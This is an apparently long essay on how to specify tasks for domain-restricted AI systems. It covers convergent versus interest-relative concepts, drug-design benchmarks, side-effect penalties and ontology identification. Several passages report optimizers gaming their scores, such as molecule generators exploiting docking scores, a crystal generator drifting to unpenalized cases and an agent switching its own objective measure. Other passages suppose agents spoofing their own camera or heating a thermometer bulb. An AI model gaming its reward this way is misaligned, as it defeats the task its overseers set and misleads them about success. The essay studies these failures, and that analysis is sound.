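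People had selected these results for their worth at more than one stage. OpenAI chose the problems it posed and then, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI calls such problems "long-standing", which means that people have failed to solve them for a long time. Epoch AI also relies on mathematicians' opinions when it sorts open problems into tiers of significance, as its *About FrontierMath* explains. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of OpenAI's questions, because the questions were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, human interests still influenced which results the company published.

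People also disagree about what makes mathematics valuable. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Understanding is an interest-relative goal because it depends on what a human mathematician can follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

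Part of a theorem's worth may be convergent, though. In the discussion of problem 124, Timothy Chow attributed the fame of Erdős's problems to Erdős's talent for picking questions whose solutions would provide tools for other problems. A theorem that shortens many other proofs would help any mathematician with limited time, human or not. A developer could try to specify this as "find a theorem that most reduces the total length of the proofs in this library". The library would still reflect what people had chosen to prove, but the system could apply the instruction without information about why they chose it.

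OpenAI's release shows that some formally stated tasks have answers that experts value, though the experts had to decide which ones. It doesn't show that a domain-restricted system could do this work, because a model that writes papers in English has learned a great deal from people.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky has often used the example of putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells but not of molecules. Nobody can do this today, so a system that succeeded would need extremely powerful biotechnology. The strawberries have no particular value, but the task tests whether developers could get such a powerful system to do one limited thing without causing a disaster and then stop.

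| Part of the task | Convergent? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | None needed |
| Cell | Yes, for a system that studies living matter | None needed |
| Identical at the cellular level | Yes, once somebody lists what must match | A pairing of cells with stated tolerances |
| Strawberry | Only with data about Earth | A sample or a genome |
| Plate | No | A flat surface at stated coordinates |
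| Without causing a disaster | No | None that is complete |

"Cell" is a good candidate for a convergent abstraction because a membrane separates each cell's chemistry from its surroundings. A 20-gram strawberry with cells a tenth of a millimetre across has about 40 million of them. The specification could require a one-to-one pairing between the cells of the two strawberries, where paired cells have matching neighbors, the same active genes and volumes within 5% of each other. It should avoid the phrase "the same type of cell", because biologists can divide cells into types more or less finely, as they can with protein domains.

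Human taste has done a lot to shape the category "strawberry". The garden strawberry arose in eighteenth-century France as a hybrid of two American species, and growers have bred it for eating ever since. But a system could recognize one from its genome and a description of the ripe fruit, without knowing that anybody eats it. The word "plate" is even easier to replace, since any flat surface will do.

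The last row is hard to state in convergent terms. A system could satisfy every other row and still turn the surrounding county into strawberry-making equipment. Limits on energy, materials and land would rule that out, but a new microbe that escapes from the laboratory might weigh a trillionth of a gram and still be within every limit when the strawberries reach the plate. No system could obey a ban on all changes outside the building, because even the laboratory's warm air drifts out. The specification would have to distinguish the microbe from the warm air, and the microbe is worse because of what it could do to the people, crops and animals that somebody wants to protect.

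## Where do interest-relative terms become unavoidable?

The strawberry task became hard to specify where an escaped microbe had to be treated differently from escaping warm air. Many other terms are also hard to translate into physics, but for different reasons, and a task-giver can do more about some of them than others.

### Bodies, roles and judgments

"Toxic to humans" is interest-relative, like "poison", but toxicologists use it mostly to describe physiological effects. A task-giver can write "kills more than 1% of liver cells at this dose" or "stops the heart", and a system can predict these effects from data about human cells and organs without representing what anybody thinks or wants. People only have to supply the list of effects and the doses. The dose matters a great deal. For example, botulinum toxin can kill by paralyzing the breathing muscles, but doctors inject tiny amounts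 of it to relax muscle spasms.

Words such as "tool", "waste" and "food" describe a role in somebody's activity. Cheesemakers once poured whey into rivers and now sell it as protein powder, although the whey hasn't changed. But a task-giver can often describe the role within a single activity. Chemists measure the waste from a process by its E factor, the mass of everything else it produces divided by the mass of the desired product. A process that makes 1 kilogram of a drug and 50 kilograms of other material has an E factor of 50. A system can calculate this once the task-giver identifies the product. The calculation would still count a by-product as waste even if the factory next door would buy it, and somebody has to decide whether to include water, which chemists traditionally left out.

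Some role terms don't involve humans. For example, sugar is food for yeast, and a system could work that out from the yeast's metabolism. Roles in human activities are harder to work out because those activities vary so much and the developers of a domain-restricted system withhold data about them.

"Harm" and "good enough" are evaluative terms, which compare outcomes as better or worse. On a common philosophical account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A mugger's cut can therefore be harmful when a surgeon's cut through the same tissue, to the same depth, is not. A physical model can predict what would otherwise have happened, but it can't determine which outcome is worse for that person.

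### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

A term might be unavoidable because it has no definition. People may disagree about what it covers even when they know all the facts, including the facts about each other. People seem to disagree this way about "harm" in hard cases, such as whether a painless death harms the person who dies.

A term might have a clear definition that refers to people's minds. For example, we could define a comfortable chair as one in which most people report no discomfort after an hour. But to apply this definition to a new design, a system has to predict what people will report.

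Finally, a term might have a physical definition that is too long to write, or that has loopholes a determined search would find. "Toxic to humans" mostly has this problem, and so does "waste" within a single factory.

A system needs a model of humans only when a definition refers directly to minds. If no definition exists, even a system that models people perfectly can't settle the hard cases. If the definition is too long, the difficulty is practical, and better science and cheaper computing can reduce it.

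### Is disease a biological category?

Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about whether "disease" is a physiological term or a value judgment. Christopher Boorse gave the best-known biological definition in 1977. He says a person has a disease if some part of their body performs its normal function less efficiently than is typical for their species, sex and age group. A part's normal function is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that group. By this definition, a kidney that filters far less blood than is typical for the person's group is diseased, whatever the person wants.

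Some early critics pointed to cases where what counts as a disease seems to depend on people's interests. Peter Sedgwick argued in 1973 that potato blight counts as a disease only because people want potatoes, and that someone who wanted to grow the parasite wouldn't call it one. Boorse has a good answer, since blight stops the plant from surviving and reproducing whatever the farmer wants. H. Tristram Engelhardt described how nineteenth-century doctors had treated masturbation as a disease. Boorse can say that those doctors were wrong about the facts, because masturbation doesn't impair any function.

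Other objections are harder to answer. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction: a part fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure is harmful by the standards of the person's culture. He noted that people don't usually call fused toes a disorder, although something went wrong in their development. Elselijn Kingma asked why Boorse compares people by age and sex and not by, say, how much they drink. A scarred liver may be typical of heavy drinkers, and the facts about that group are biological too. Boorse has replied that he is describing the concept pathologists use. That is a fair defense of his theory as an account of medicine, but a system without pathologists' habits might then choose different groups.

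Someone also has to decide how far below typical functioning counts as disease. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This change in definition raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32% to 46%. The specialists weighed the risk of strokes and heart attacks against the burden of treatment.

The contraceptive pill suppresses a normal function, so on Boorse's definition it seems to cause a disease in everyone it works for. Boorse can accept this, because he doesn't claim that every disease is bad or that doctors should treat it. But a system told to remove all disease would restore the fertility of people taking the pill.

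Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, goes further than most of these critics. He argues that the aims behind a category, including ethical and political ones, help to fix its boundary. One case is oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis for children who are persistently angry and defiant. Whether a child is defiant depends partly on which rules adults expect the child to follow. Brigandt also observes that different aims can call for different boundaries. For example, a wide definition of the disorder might get help to more children but would also stigmatize more of them.

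Once a task-giver has fixed the comparison group, the functions and the threshold, a system can apply Boorse's definition using physiological data alone. For a blocked artery or a failing kidney, the result will nearly always match what patients and doctors mean by "disease". It will match less well for risk factors, fertility and much of psychiatry, where the word often means a condition that people have reason to want treated.

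### "A safe medicine for this illness"

Suppose a doctor asks for a safe medicine for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly, inflamed patches of skin. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of drug-design tasks that includes something close to this request, written entirely as formulas.

The formulas replace "this illness" with a pocket on a protein called TYK2, which relays immune signals involved in psoriasis. A task-giver can identify the protein by its amino acid sequence, so the system doesn't need to know about the symptoms. But this leaves out the skin itself. A molecule could fit TYK2 perfectly and do little for a patient whose inflammation mainly depends on another pathway. Deucravacitinib, an approved psoriasis drug, binds this pocket. In one of its main trials, 58% of patients taking it improved by at least 75% on a standard severity score within 16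 weeks, against 13% on a placebo. So even with a very good solution to the protein task, about two in five patients didn't improve that much.

The task replaces "medicine" with a requirement that the molecule have a better docking score for the TYK2 pocket than deucravacitinib has. Docking software fits a model of the molecule into a model of the pocket and estimates how tightly the two would bind. *What Ails Generative Structure-based Drug Design* (2024) points out that docking scores don't distinguish an inhibitor, which blocks a protein, from an agonist, which activates it. A molecule could therefore meet the requirement but activate TYK2, which would probably make psoriasis worse. The task-giver could also require the molecule to halve TYK2's signaling in a cell at a stated concentration, which is still a physical condition but much harder to compute.

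A medicine must also reach its target in the body, and chemists must be able to make it. The benchmark partly covers this with a score for ease of synthesis and another called QED, which measures how closely properties such as a molecule's size resemble those of known drugs. The QED formula uses only chemical properties, but its curves were fitted to drugs that people had chosen to develop.

"Safe" becomes a protein to avoid. TYK2 has close relatives, JAK1 and JAK2, and blocking JAK2 too strongly can cause anemia. Each task names one pocket to avoid and asks for the molecule with the largest gap:

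gap = docking score for TYK2 − docking score for the pocket to avoid

Suppose one molecule scores 11 for TYK2 and 8 for JAK1, and another scores 13 and 9. The second ranks higher because the gap between its scores is 4 rather than 3. Docking scores estimate binding energies in kilocalories per mole, and at body temperature each additional 1.4 kcal/mol makes binding about ten times tighter. If the scores are right, the second molecule binds JAK1 about five times as tightly as the first. This may be acceptable, because it also binds TYK2 more than 20 times as tightly, so a patient could take less of it. But the formula doesn't include the dose, so somebody has to add it.

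The list of proteins a drug must avoid can grow, since human genes encode about 20,000 proteins, but even a complete list wouldn't be enough. Terfenadine, an allergy drug, blocks a channel that keeps the heart in rhythm. The liver usually breaks down nearly all of the drug first, but grapefruit juice and some antifungal drugs slow this down. Some patients died, and terfenadine left the American market in 1998. A specification could have covered this in physical terms by limiting the drug's concentration in the blood under many combinations of diet and other medicines. Interest-relative terms become unavoidable here because the list of physical conditions gets too long.

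Other parts of "safe" depend on people's minds. Doctors learn about nausea and fatigue mainly by asking patients. A task-giver could prohibit activation of a receptor involved in vomiting, but that would miss nausea with other causes. The risks people accept also depend on the benefit, so someone with a life-threatening cancer may accept vomiting that someone with psoriasis would refuse. *Application of Reinforcement Learning Techniques in De Novo Drug Design*, a systematic review, describes how to balance toxicity, binding and other goals in a score as an unresolved problem. A person can choose the weights in advance, like the other numbers in a specification, but then has to foresee every trade-off the system will meet.

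Existing systems do well on the formulas. Simonyan and colleagues allowed each system 3,000 scored molecules per run, and the best one reached an average gap of 4.41 on three tasks it had not been tuned on. Taken literally, that gap means the molecules bind TYK2 more than a thousand times as tightly as the protein they are meant to avoid. But these are only computed scores, and the methods used to reach high scores have had problems in the past.

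### What optimizers do with stand-ins

A system that searches for the highest score tends to find cases where the score is high but the goal isn't met, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early example, from *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018), the score rewarded molecules that dissolve better in oil than in water and penalized those that looked hard to make. The optimizer added as many aromatic rings as it could, which raised the first part of the score but sharply lowered the second. It then attached large numbers of halogen atoms, which brought the second part back up. The total was about ten times higher than before, but the molecules didn't look like realistic candidates for any use.

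A score can also look robust only because nobody has searched hard enough. In *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023), a docking score with added chemical conditions at first seemed to keep optimizers on realistic molecules. With ten times as many attempts, several optimizers found unrealistic molecules that scored very well.

Adding atoms to a molecule can raise its docking score whether or not they improve the drug, because more atoms usually make more contacts with the protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a generator can raise the score by appending long, flexible carbon chains, which make the molecule harder to synthesize and less able to cross membranes. According to *From Theory to Therapy* (2024), molecules from newer generators had much better docking scores, but their estimated ability to bind specifically to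 one protein had stayed flat or worsened.

It isn't always clear that the optimizer is to blame. In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues trained three models to predict whether molecules would be active against a protein, then used an optimizer to maximize the score from one of them. Of the other two, one differed only in its random starting point and the other only in which half of the data it had learned from, yet both gave the optimized molecules much lower scores. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizer was exploiting quirks of a single model.

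Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, found that the models already disagreed about ordinary molecules that none of them had seen. For EGFR, a cancer-related protein, the first model rated the best of these molecules 0.5 to 0.6, but the model trained on the other half of the data gave them less than 0.2. Each dataset had fewer than 850 molecules, and one had only 40 active ones. When Langevin and colleagues built new tasks on which the models agreed from the start, the failure didn't appear. They acknowledged that optimizers might still exploit quirks, and that many of the generated molecules were unstable or impossible to make. Their result suggests that better predictors can prevent much reward hacking, at least under moderate search.

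Another remedy is to keep the search near molecules on which the predictors are reliable. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) set the reward to zero unless a molecule was similar enough to the training data for each of three predictors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program chose minimum similarities of 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for crossing membranes. The resulting molecules shared a core structure with known EGFR drugs and included an approved drug. Without these limits, the optimizer produced molecules that had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. The drawback is that the limits keep the system close to chemistry that people have already explored.

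Patching the score directly can create new loopholes, even when every term in it is convergent. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a system that earned rewards for crystals with lower energy than their known competitors. The researchers withheld the reward when few competitors were known, because the comparison was then unreliable. But the system also received no penalty in those cases, so it drifted toward them and began to produce crystals of a single element. The researchers then penalized single-element crystals.

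Recent results suggest that unreliable scores remain a central difficulty. *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) replayed nine past drug projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca with an AI agent that could revise its own objectives. The agent met the main targets in six of them. Success depended much more on how reliable the predictive models were for the chemistry the agent proposed than on how it generated molecules. In one project, the solubility target lay outside the range of the predictor's training data, so the agent switched to a different measure of solubility by itself. Four chemists couldn't tell the agent's molecules from those the companies had made. The agent's results were all predictions, and it ran each project only once per method.

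Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* that docking scores were easy to raise without chemical insight. With 30 attempts per molecule, a program that made random single edits improved docking scores more than an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. The agent did better on drug-likeness. On another benchmark, its total score fell from 14.44 to 4.85 when the researchers hid the task names, descriptions and reference compounds. A script that submitted the references and small variants of them scored 12.16 without a language model. A domain-restricted system without such references would presumably lose the same advantage.

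One promising fix relies even more heavily on human knowledge. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026) replaced a numerical score with a language model that judged candidate molecules against goals written in ordinary language. The generator's peptides rose from 8.81 to 69.06 on a predictor of anticancer activity that was not used in training, compared with 57.04 for the best rival method. The language model could detect problems that nobody had written into a formula, but it had learned to do so from text written by people.

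These failures have two different causes. Docking software may predict binding incorrectly, and better physics can correct that without any reference to people. But even a perfect measurement of binding would not show whether a patient is better off.

### Side effects without human values

A medicine without side effects is harder to ask for than one that avoids particular proteins, because the request covers effects that nobody has thought to list. AI safety researchers have a similar problem with systems that act in the world, and some have tried to measure side effects in general without specifying which ones matter.

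*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a side effect as a loss of options. The reachability of a state s from a state x is

R(x; s) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action can achieve

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to s, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The penalty compares the current state, x, with the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing, x₀:

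penalty = average over all states s of max(R(x₀; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a vase stands on a table. If the system moves the vase to a shelf, it needs one step to restore the original state, so that state's reachability drops from 1 to 0.9. If the system smashes the vase, the reachability drops to 0. For that state alone, the penalty for smashing the vase is therefore ten times the penalty for moving it, even though the formula has no term for how much people like vases.

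Comparing with doing nothing can give a system a reason to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. If x₀ is the state in which the system never acted, the vase is broken in x₀, so the system could lower its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise version avoids this by comparing, at each moment, with what would happen if the system did nothing from then on.

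Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states to measure side effects. The designers choose a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalize the system whenever an action increases or decreases its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. A system that took over a county to grow strawberries would become better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty would be large. In small simulated worlds, random goals were enough to prevent many of the side effects the researchers had built into them.

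Either measure might help with the microbe, because a microbe that spreads and can't be recalled removes many options, while warm air soon disperses. Both measures have an advantage over a list of forbidden effects, because nobody has to think of microbes in advance.

But someone still has to decide what counts as a different state. At the level of single molecules, every action is irreversible, since nobody can return the air in a room to its exact earlier arrangement. The measure becomes useful only after a coarse-graining that treats those arrangements as one state but intact and broken vases as different states. Convergent abstractions could supply part of that coarse-graining, because a vase is a solid object and a particular arrangement of air isn't. But pebbles are solid objects too, so every pebble in the garden would count as much as a vase. Giving the vase more weight, or choosing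 extra goals that involve vases, brings human interests back in.

A drug could cause six hours of agony and leave the body exactly as it was. Relative reachability would penalize this drug very little, because everything is soon reachable again, but it would heavily penalize the eradication of smallpox, which permanently removes a possible state of the world. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let a system do useful work. The two proposals fit his argument fairly well. They can make a system cautious about large and permanent changes, but they don't distinguish changes people mind from changes they welcome.

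### Are human categories convergent too?

Defenders of natural abstractions can concede that "waste" and "harm" depend on what people want, but reply that people are part of the world too. Anyone predicting what a household puts in its bins would benefit from a concept of waste. On this view, any capable modeler of people would converge on human categories.

Wentworth once estimated about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things humans care about are natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values as a whole are a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. This distinction is reasonable, because people who disagree about how much liberty matters usually share the concept well enough to argue about it. The figures are one researcher's judgment, not measurements, but the claim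 is plausible for a modeler with plenty of data about human life.

A domain-restricted system doesn't have that data, so it isn't one of the modelers who would share these concepts. The natural latent theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns two modelers who observe the same parts of the world. People learn what waste is partly by seeing what others throw away, which the system has never observed.

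Developers could supply examples, such as a thousand by-products that a factory discards and a thousand that it sells. The system might then learn a chemical rule that fits the examples but fails when prices change. Or it might work out that the labels depend on what buyers want, in which case it has begun to model people. Better examples make the second outcome more likely, because they contain more information about the buyers.

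Bodily terms can replace some interest-relative terms. A developer can include data about human cells and organs while leaving out data about human behavior and opinions. The system could then learn what liver failure is as well as any physiologist, and could design drugs that don't cause it. But it could not work out whether a patient would rather put up with psoriasis than feel drowsy every afternoon.

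## How can a task-giver pick out the right concept inside the system?

Suppose an engineer wants a chemistry system to find a material that superconducts at 300 kelvin. The system has a good concept of temperature, but represents it somewhere among thousands of internal numbers, and the engineer has only a word and a figure. The request doesn't specify a task for the system until someone connects that word and figure to the system's representation of temperature.

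Wentworth and Lorell suggest that two agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have a natural latent, and use a word for that latent. For example, an engineer could point to two distant chunks of a settled gas and ask for the variable the system uses to explain what they have in common. But the translation theorem guarantees only that the engineer's variable and the system's contain the same information. If the engineer's variable is temperature, T, the system's could be T³ or 1/T, and a request for samples at 300 would pick out the wrong ones. So the engineer still has to match words to the system's variables.

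Observing the system's behavior won't identify the right concept inside it either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a way to infer how an environment works from an agent's choices. This method might show that a system understands heat flow, but not which of its internal numbers represent temperature. The paper also notes that one may be able to fit a world model and preferences to an agent that acts at random, even though such an agent needs neither.

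### Diamonds after nuclear physics

AI safety researchers call this problem ontology identification, where an agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in its model of the world. The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's writing. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an agent with practically unlimited computing power whose only goal is to create as much diamond as it can. Diamond seems an ideal choice because it has a precise physical definition that doesn't refer to what people want. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom has six protons and any number of neutrons.

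Defining diamond by how many carbon neighbors each carbon atom has still took some care. An early text gave the number as three, which describes graphite, and a reader on Arbital asked, "Shouldn't this be four?" The corrected definition also counts the central atom in every molecule of neopentane, which is a gas at room temperature. A maximizer would still choose diamond, because nearly every carbon atom in it counts, compared with one in five in neopentane. But someone who asked only for a gram of such atoms could receive neopentane instead.

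Finding the concept of diamond inside the agent is harder. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could predict its sensory inputs. Its programmers know what each program's inputs and outputs mean, but a program could represent the world in any format, so no general rule can extract the number of diamonds from it. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds would fail too, because it could show pictures to its own camera.

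The article then simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent represents the world in a fixed format. Suppose programmers who know chemistry but not nuclear physics build an agent that considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. It represents a carbon atom as a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure the amount of diamond, the agent counts the type-6 tokens that have exactly four other type-6 tokens on their lists.

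The agent then sees experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and carry on making diamonds. But this agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would therefore try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

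Letting the agent consider other kinds of world would prevent this failure. But its goal would still refer to type-6 tokens, which a better model might not contain, so the agent would need a way to attach the goal to the right part of the new model. Arbital calls this utility rebinding.

Rebinding can force a choice that the old definition left open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have intended to include or exclude it. So even a convergent term can develop borderline cases that can be settled only by appeal to somebody's interests.

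According to Arbital, trouble is likely well before anyone discovers new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as wings for aircraft design and atoms for chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond at any time. Retraining a chemistry system could also change how it represents diamond.

The agent could ask its programmers when it is unsure, but then it also has to find the programmers in its new model. Asking is a worse option for a domain-restricted system, because its developers don't want it to reason about who they are and what they meant. The system could instead list the ambiguous cases and stop, and a person could answer in physical terms.

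### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early account of what an agent could do when its goal no longer fits its model. His opening example is an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so the agent no longer knows how to evaluate its situation.

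Thomson defined temperature by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and releases. His definition doesn't mention atoms, and it survived the arrival of quantum physics. This suggests that if a task-giver defines a term at the scale of the task, discoveries about smaller scales are less likely to undermine the definition.

De Blanc's own method translates states of the new model back into the old one. For each new state s, the agent works out which old states o it might correspond to, and with what probability. It then averages their utilities (utility is a score for how well a state meets the goal):

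U_new(s) = sum over all old states o of P(o | s) × U_old(o)

To choose the probabilities, the agent also needs a translation from the old model to the new one. It can then predict the result of an action by translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. With good translations, these predictions nearly match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the two models swap roles, and the models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and uses a simple search program to minimize the total.

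He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs was:

| New place | Old place it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
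| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end correctly keeps its utility of 1, and every other place gets 0. This goal was easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. That compromise is sensible for a corridor, but doing the same with carbon-14 would mean counting each atom as half an atom of carbon, which nobody would want. A longer copy of the Arbital article, *ontology identification*, recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous matches rather than averaging over them.

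De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Arbital says that nobody has even a candidate formula for rebinding. This slightly understates de Blanc's work, but it is accurate for anything as complicated as real physics.

Language models offer a more practical solution. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents a system that plays unfamiliar games and keeps a description of its goal in ordinary language. At each new level, it converts this description into a set of yes-or-no requirements about the objects it finds there. For this conversion, it uses Claude Opus 4.8, which learned from a huge amount of human writing and so has the knowledge that a domain-restricted system lacks.

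### Definitions, measurements and examples

Without ordinary language, a task-giver can still use a formal definition, a measurement procedure or labeled examples. For diamond, these might look as follows:

| | Specification | What the system needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | Carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others | Known concepts of carbon, atom and bond | A better model may lack those concepts |
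| Measurement procedure | A sample that scatters X-rays in this pattern | A connection to the instrument | The system may change the reading without making diamond |
| Labeled examples | A thousand samples marked "diamond" or "not diamond" | Data about each sample | Many different rules fit the same examples |

A task-giver can write a formal definition without knowing where the system stores its concept of carbon. *Ontology identification* suggests a program that would search the system's model for things made of six small parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. In today's physics the small parts would be electrons, protons and neutrons. If the model changed, the program could search again. Newman's objection to purely structural descriptions applies here, because a program allowed to use any relations, however artificial,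 could find this pattern in almost anything. The program must therefore be limited to relations that the model itself uses, so developers must already understand the model's format fairly well.

Units of measurement show how much people can specify by definition once they share the basic concepts. The kilogram used to be the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. *The International System of Units (SI)*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists the seven constants whose exact values now define the units. One of them, the Boltzmann constant, relates temperature to energy, so it would settle whether the chemistry system's variable was T or T³. A task-giver could define 300 kelvin as the temperature at which the atoms in thin helium gas have an average kinetic energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

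One of the seven constants that define the SI units still depends on human vision. The luminous efficacy constant converts the power of a particular green light into the brightness people perceive. A system could use the figure without knowing about eyes, but physics alone would give it no reason to single out that color.

Metrologists have also moved a unit from one theory of timekeeping to another. According to BIPM's list of decisions, a definition ratified in 1960 based the second on the length of the year 1900, and a 1967 definition based it on radiation from caesium atoms. They set the new second at 9,192,631,770 periods of that radiation so that it would match the old one.

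Redefining the second again has proved harder. Optical clocks are now up to 100 times more accurate than the caesium definition allows, but Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt* reports that an international conference in October 2026 couldn't agree on which atom or group of atoms should replace caesium. The next proposal is due in 2030. Raising an optical clock by a centimetre measurably changes its rate, so people who compare distant clocks have to agree on a reference height. Few tasks need such precision. If a specification allows an error of one part in a million, it doesn't matter which atom the metrologists choose. Stating a tolerance can protect other terms from changes in theory in the same way.

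Designers of messages to extraterrestrials can't assume that their readers know human notation, as metrologists can. The plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, define their units with a drawing of hydrogen changing from one state to another. This transition gives off radiation with a wavelength of about 21 centimetres and a period of about 0.7 nanoseconds, so it supplies units of length and time. A binary 8 beside a drawing of a woman gives her height as eight wavelengths, or about 1.7 metres.

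Any capable physicist would probably know the hydrogen transition, but might not recognize the Pioneer plaque's drawing of it, two circles joined by a line. The art historian Ernst Gombrich objected that the arrow showing the spacecraft's path would mean nothing to beings whose ancestors had never shot arrows. AI developers are in a better position, because they design the system's inputs and can set the notation in advance.

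In 1960, the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages that uses no pictures. It begins with groups of pulses for numbers, followed by many true statements such as 3 > 2, from which the receiver can work out what the signs mean. To teach the second as a unit of time, the sender transmits a long pulse and then its duration as a number. Definitions always rest on some undefined signs, and Freudenthal used examples and measurements to connect those signs to the world.

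Lincos later teaches words for behavior through conversations in which one speaker sets a problem and judges another's answer good or bad. To follow them, a receiver has to understand the speakers as agents with standards. Freudenthal therefore had to give the receiver a model of people to teach these words, though he didn't need one to teach arithmetic or time.

Measurement procedures have the advantage that the system's instruments can stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc considered defining goals by sensor readings for this reason, but rejected the idea because programmers care about the world and not the readings. An agent that has to make a thermometer read 300 could warm only the bulb. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that revise their beliefs about causes, treats it as reasonable to assume that an agent can always observe its own utility. But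 for a real task, someone would first have to build an instrument that measures success and can't be fooled.

BIPM publishes measurement methods in *Practical realization of the definition of some important units*, separately from the definitions themselves, so that it can revise the methods more often. The definition of the kelvin used to depend on the exact conditions under which ice, water and vapor coexist, so nobody could realize the unit more accurately than they could reproduce those conditions. A task-giver could likewise define success by a physical quantity and treat each measurement of it as evidence that a better measurement can replace.

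Labeled examples are the easiest to supply, and researchers have used them to find concepts in models trained only on biological sequences. In 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou published a study of one such model, ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences. They used sparse autoencoders to separate its internal states into features, then compared these with the labels in a protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched known concepts, such as binding sites. These features covered as many as 143 concepts, while individual neurons covered at most 15. This is encouraging for domain-restricted systems, although it shows only that the model has features for things biologists had already labeled.

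A feature can match the labels well and also respond to something else. Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, has a feature that responds to viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a defense against future infections. If a task-giver used this feature to mean "dormant virus" and asked for a bacterium with no dormant viruses, the system might delete the bacterium's defenses too.

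### When concepts separate under search

An image classifier can mistake a slightly altered apple for a toaster. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes such mistakes to a small mismatch between the category people use and the one a network learns from labeled pictures. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the mismatch, but someone who searches for it can find it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore distinguish categories that agree on most cases from categories that agree on all cases.

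Their remedy imitates human vision. People see objects from many distances, with eyes that constantly make small movements, so the researchers gave their classifier each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and small shifts. They also combined the predictions of several layers of the network, because earlier layers may still classify a picture as a dog after it has been altered to make the final layer classify it as a car. The rule for combining the predictions limits the influence of any one overconfident layer.

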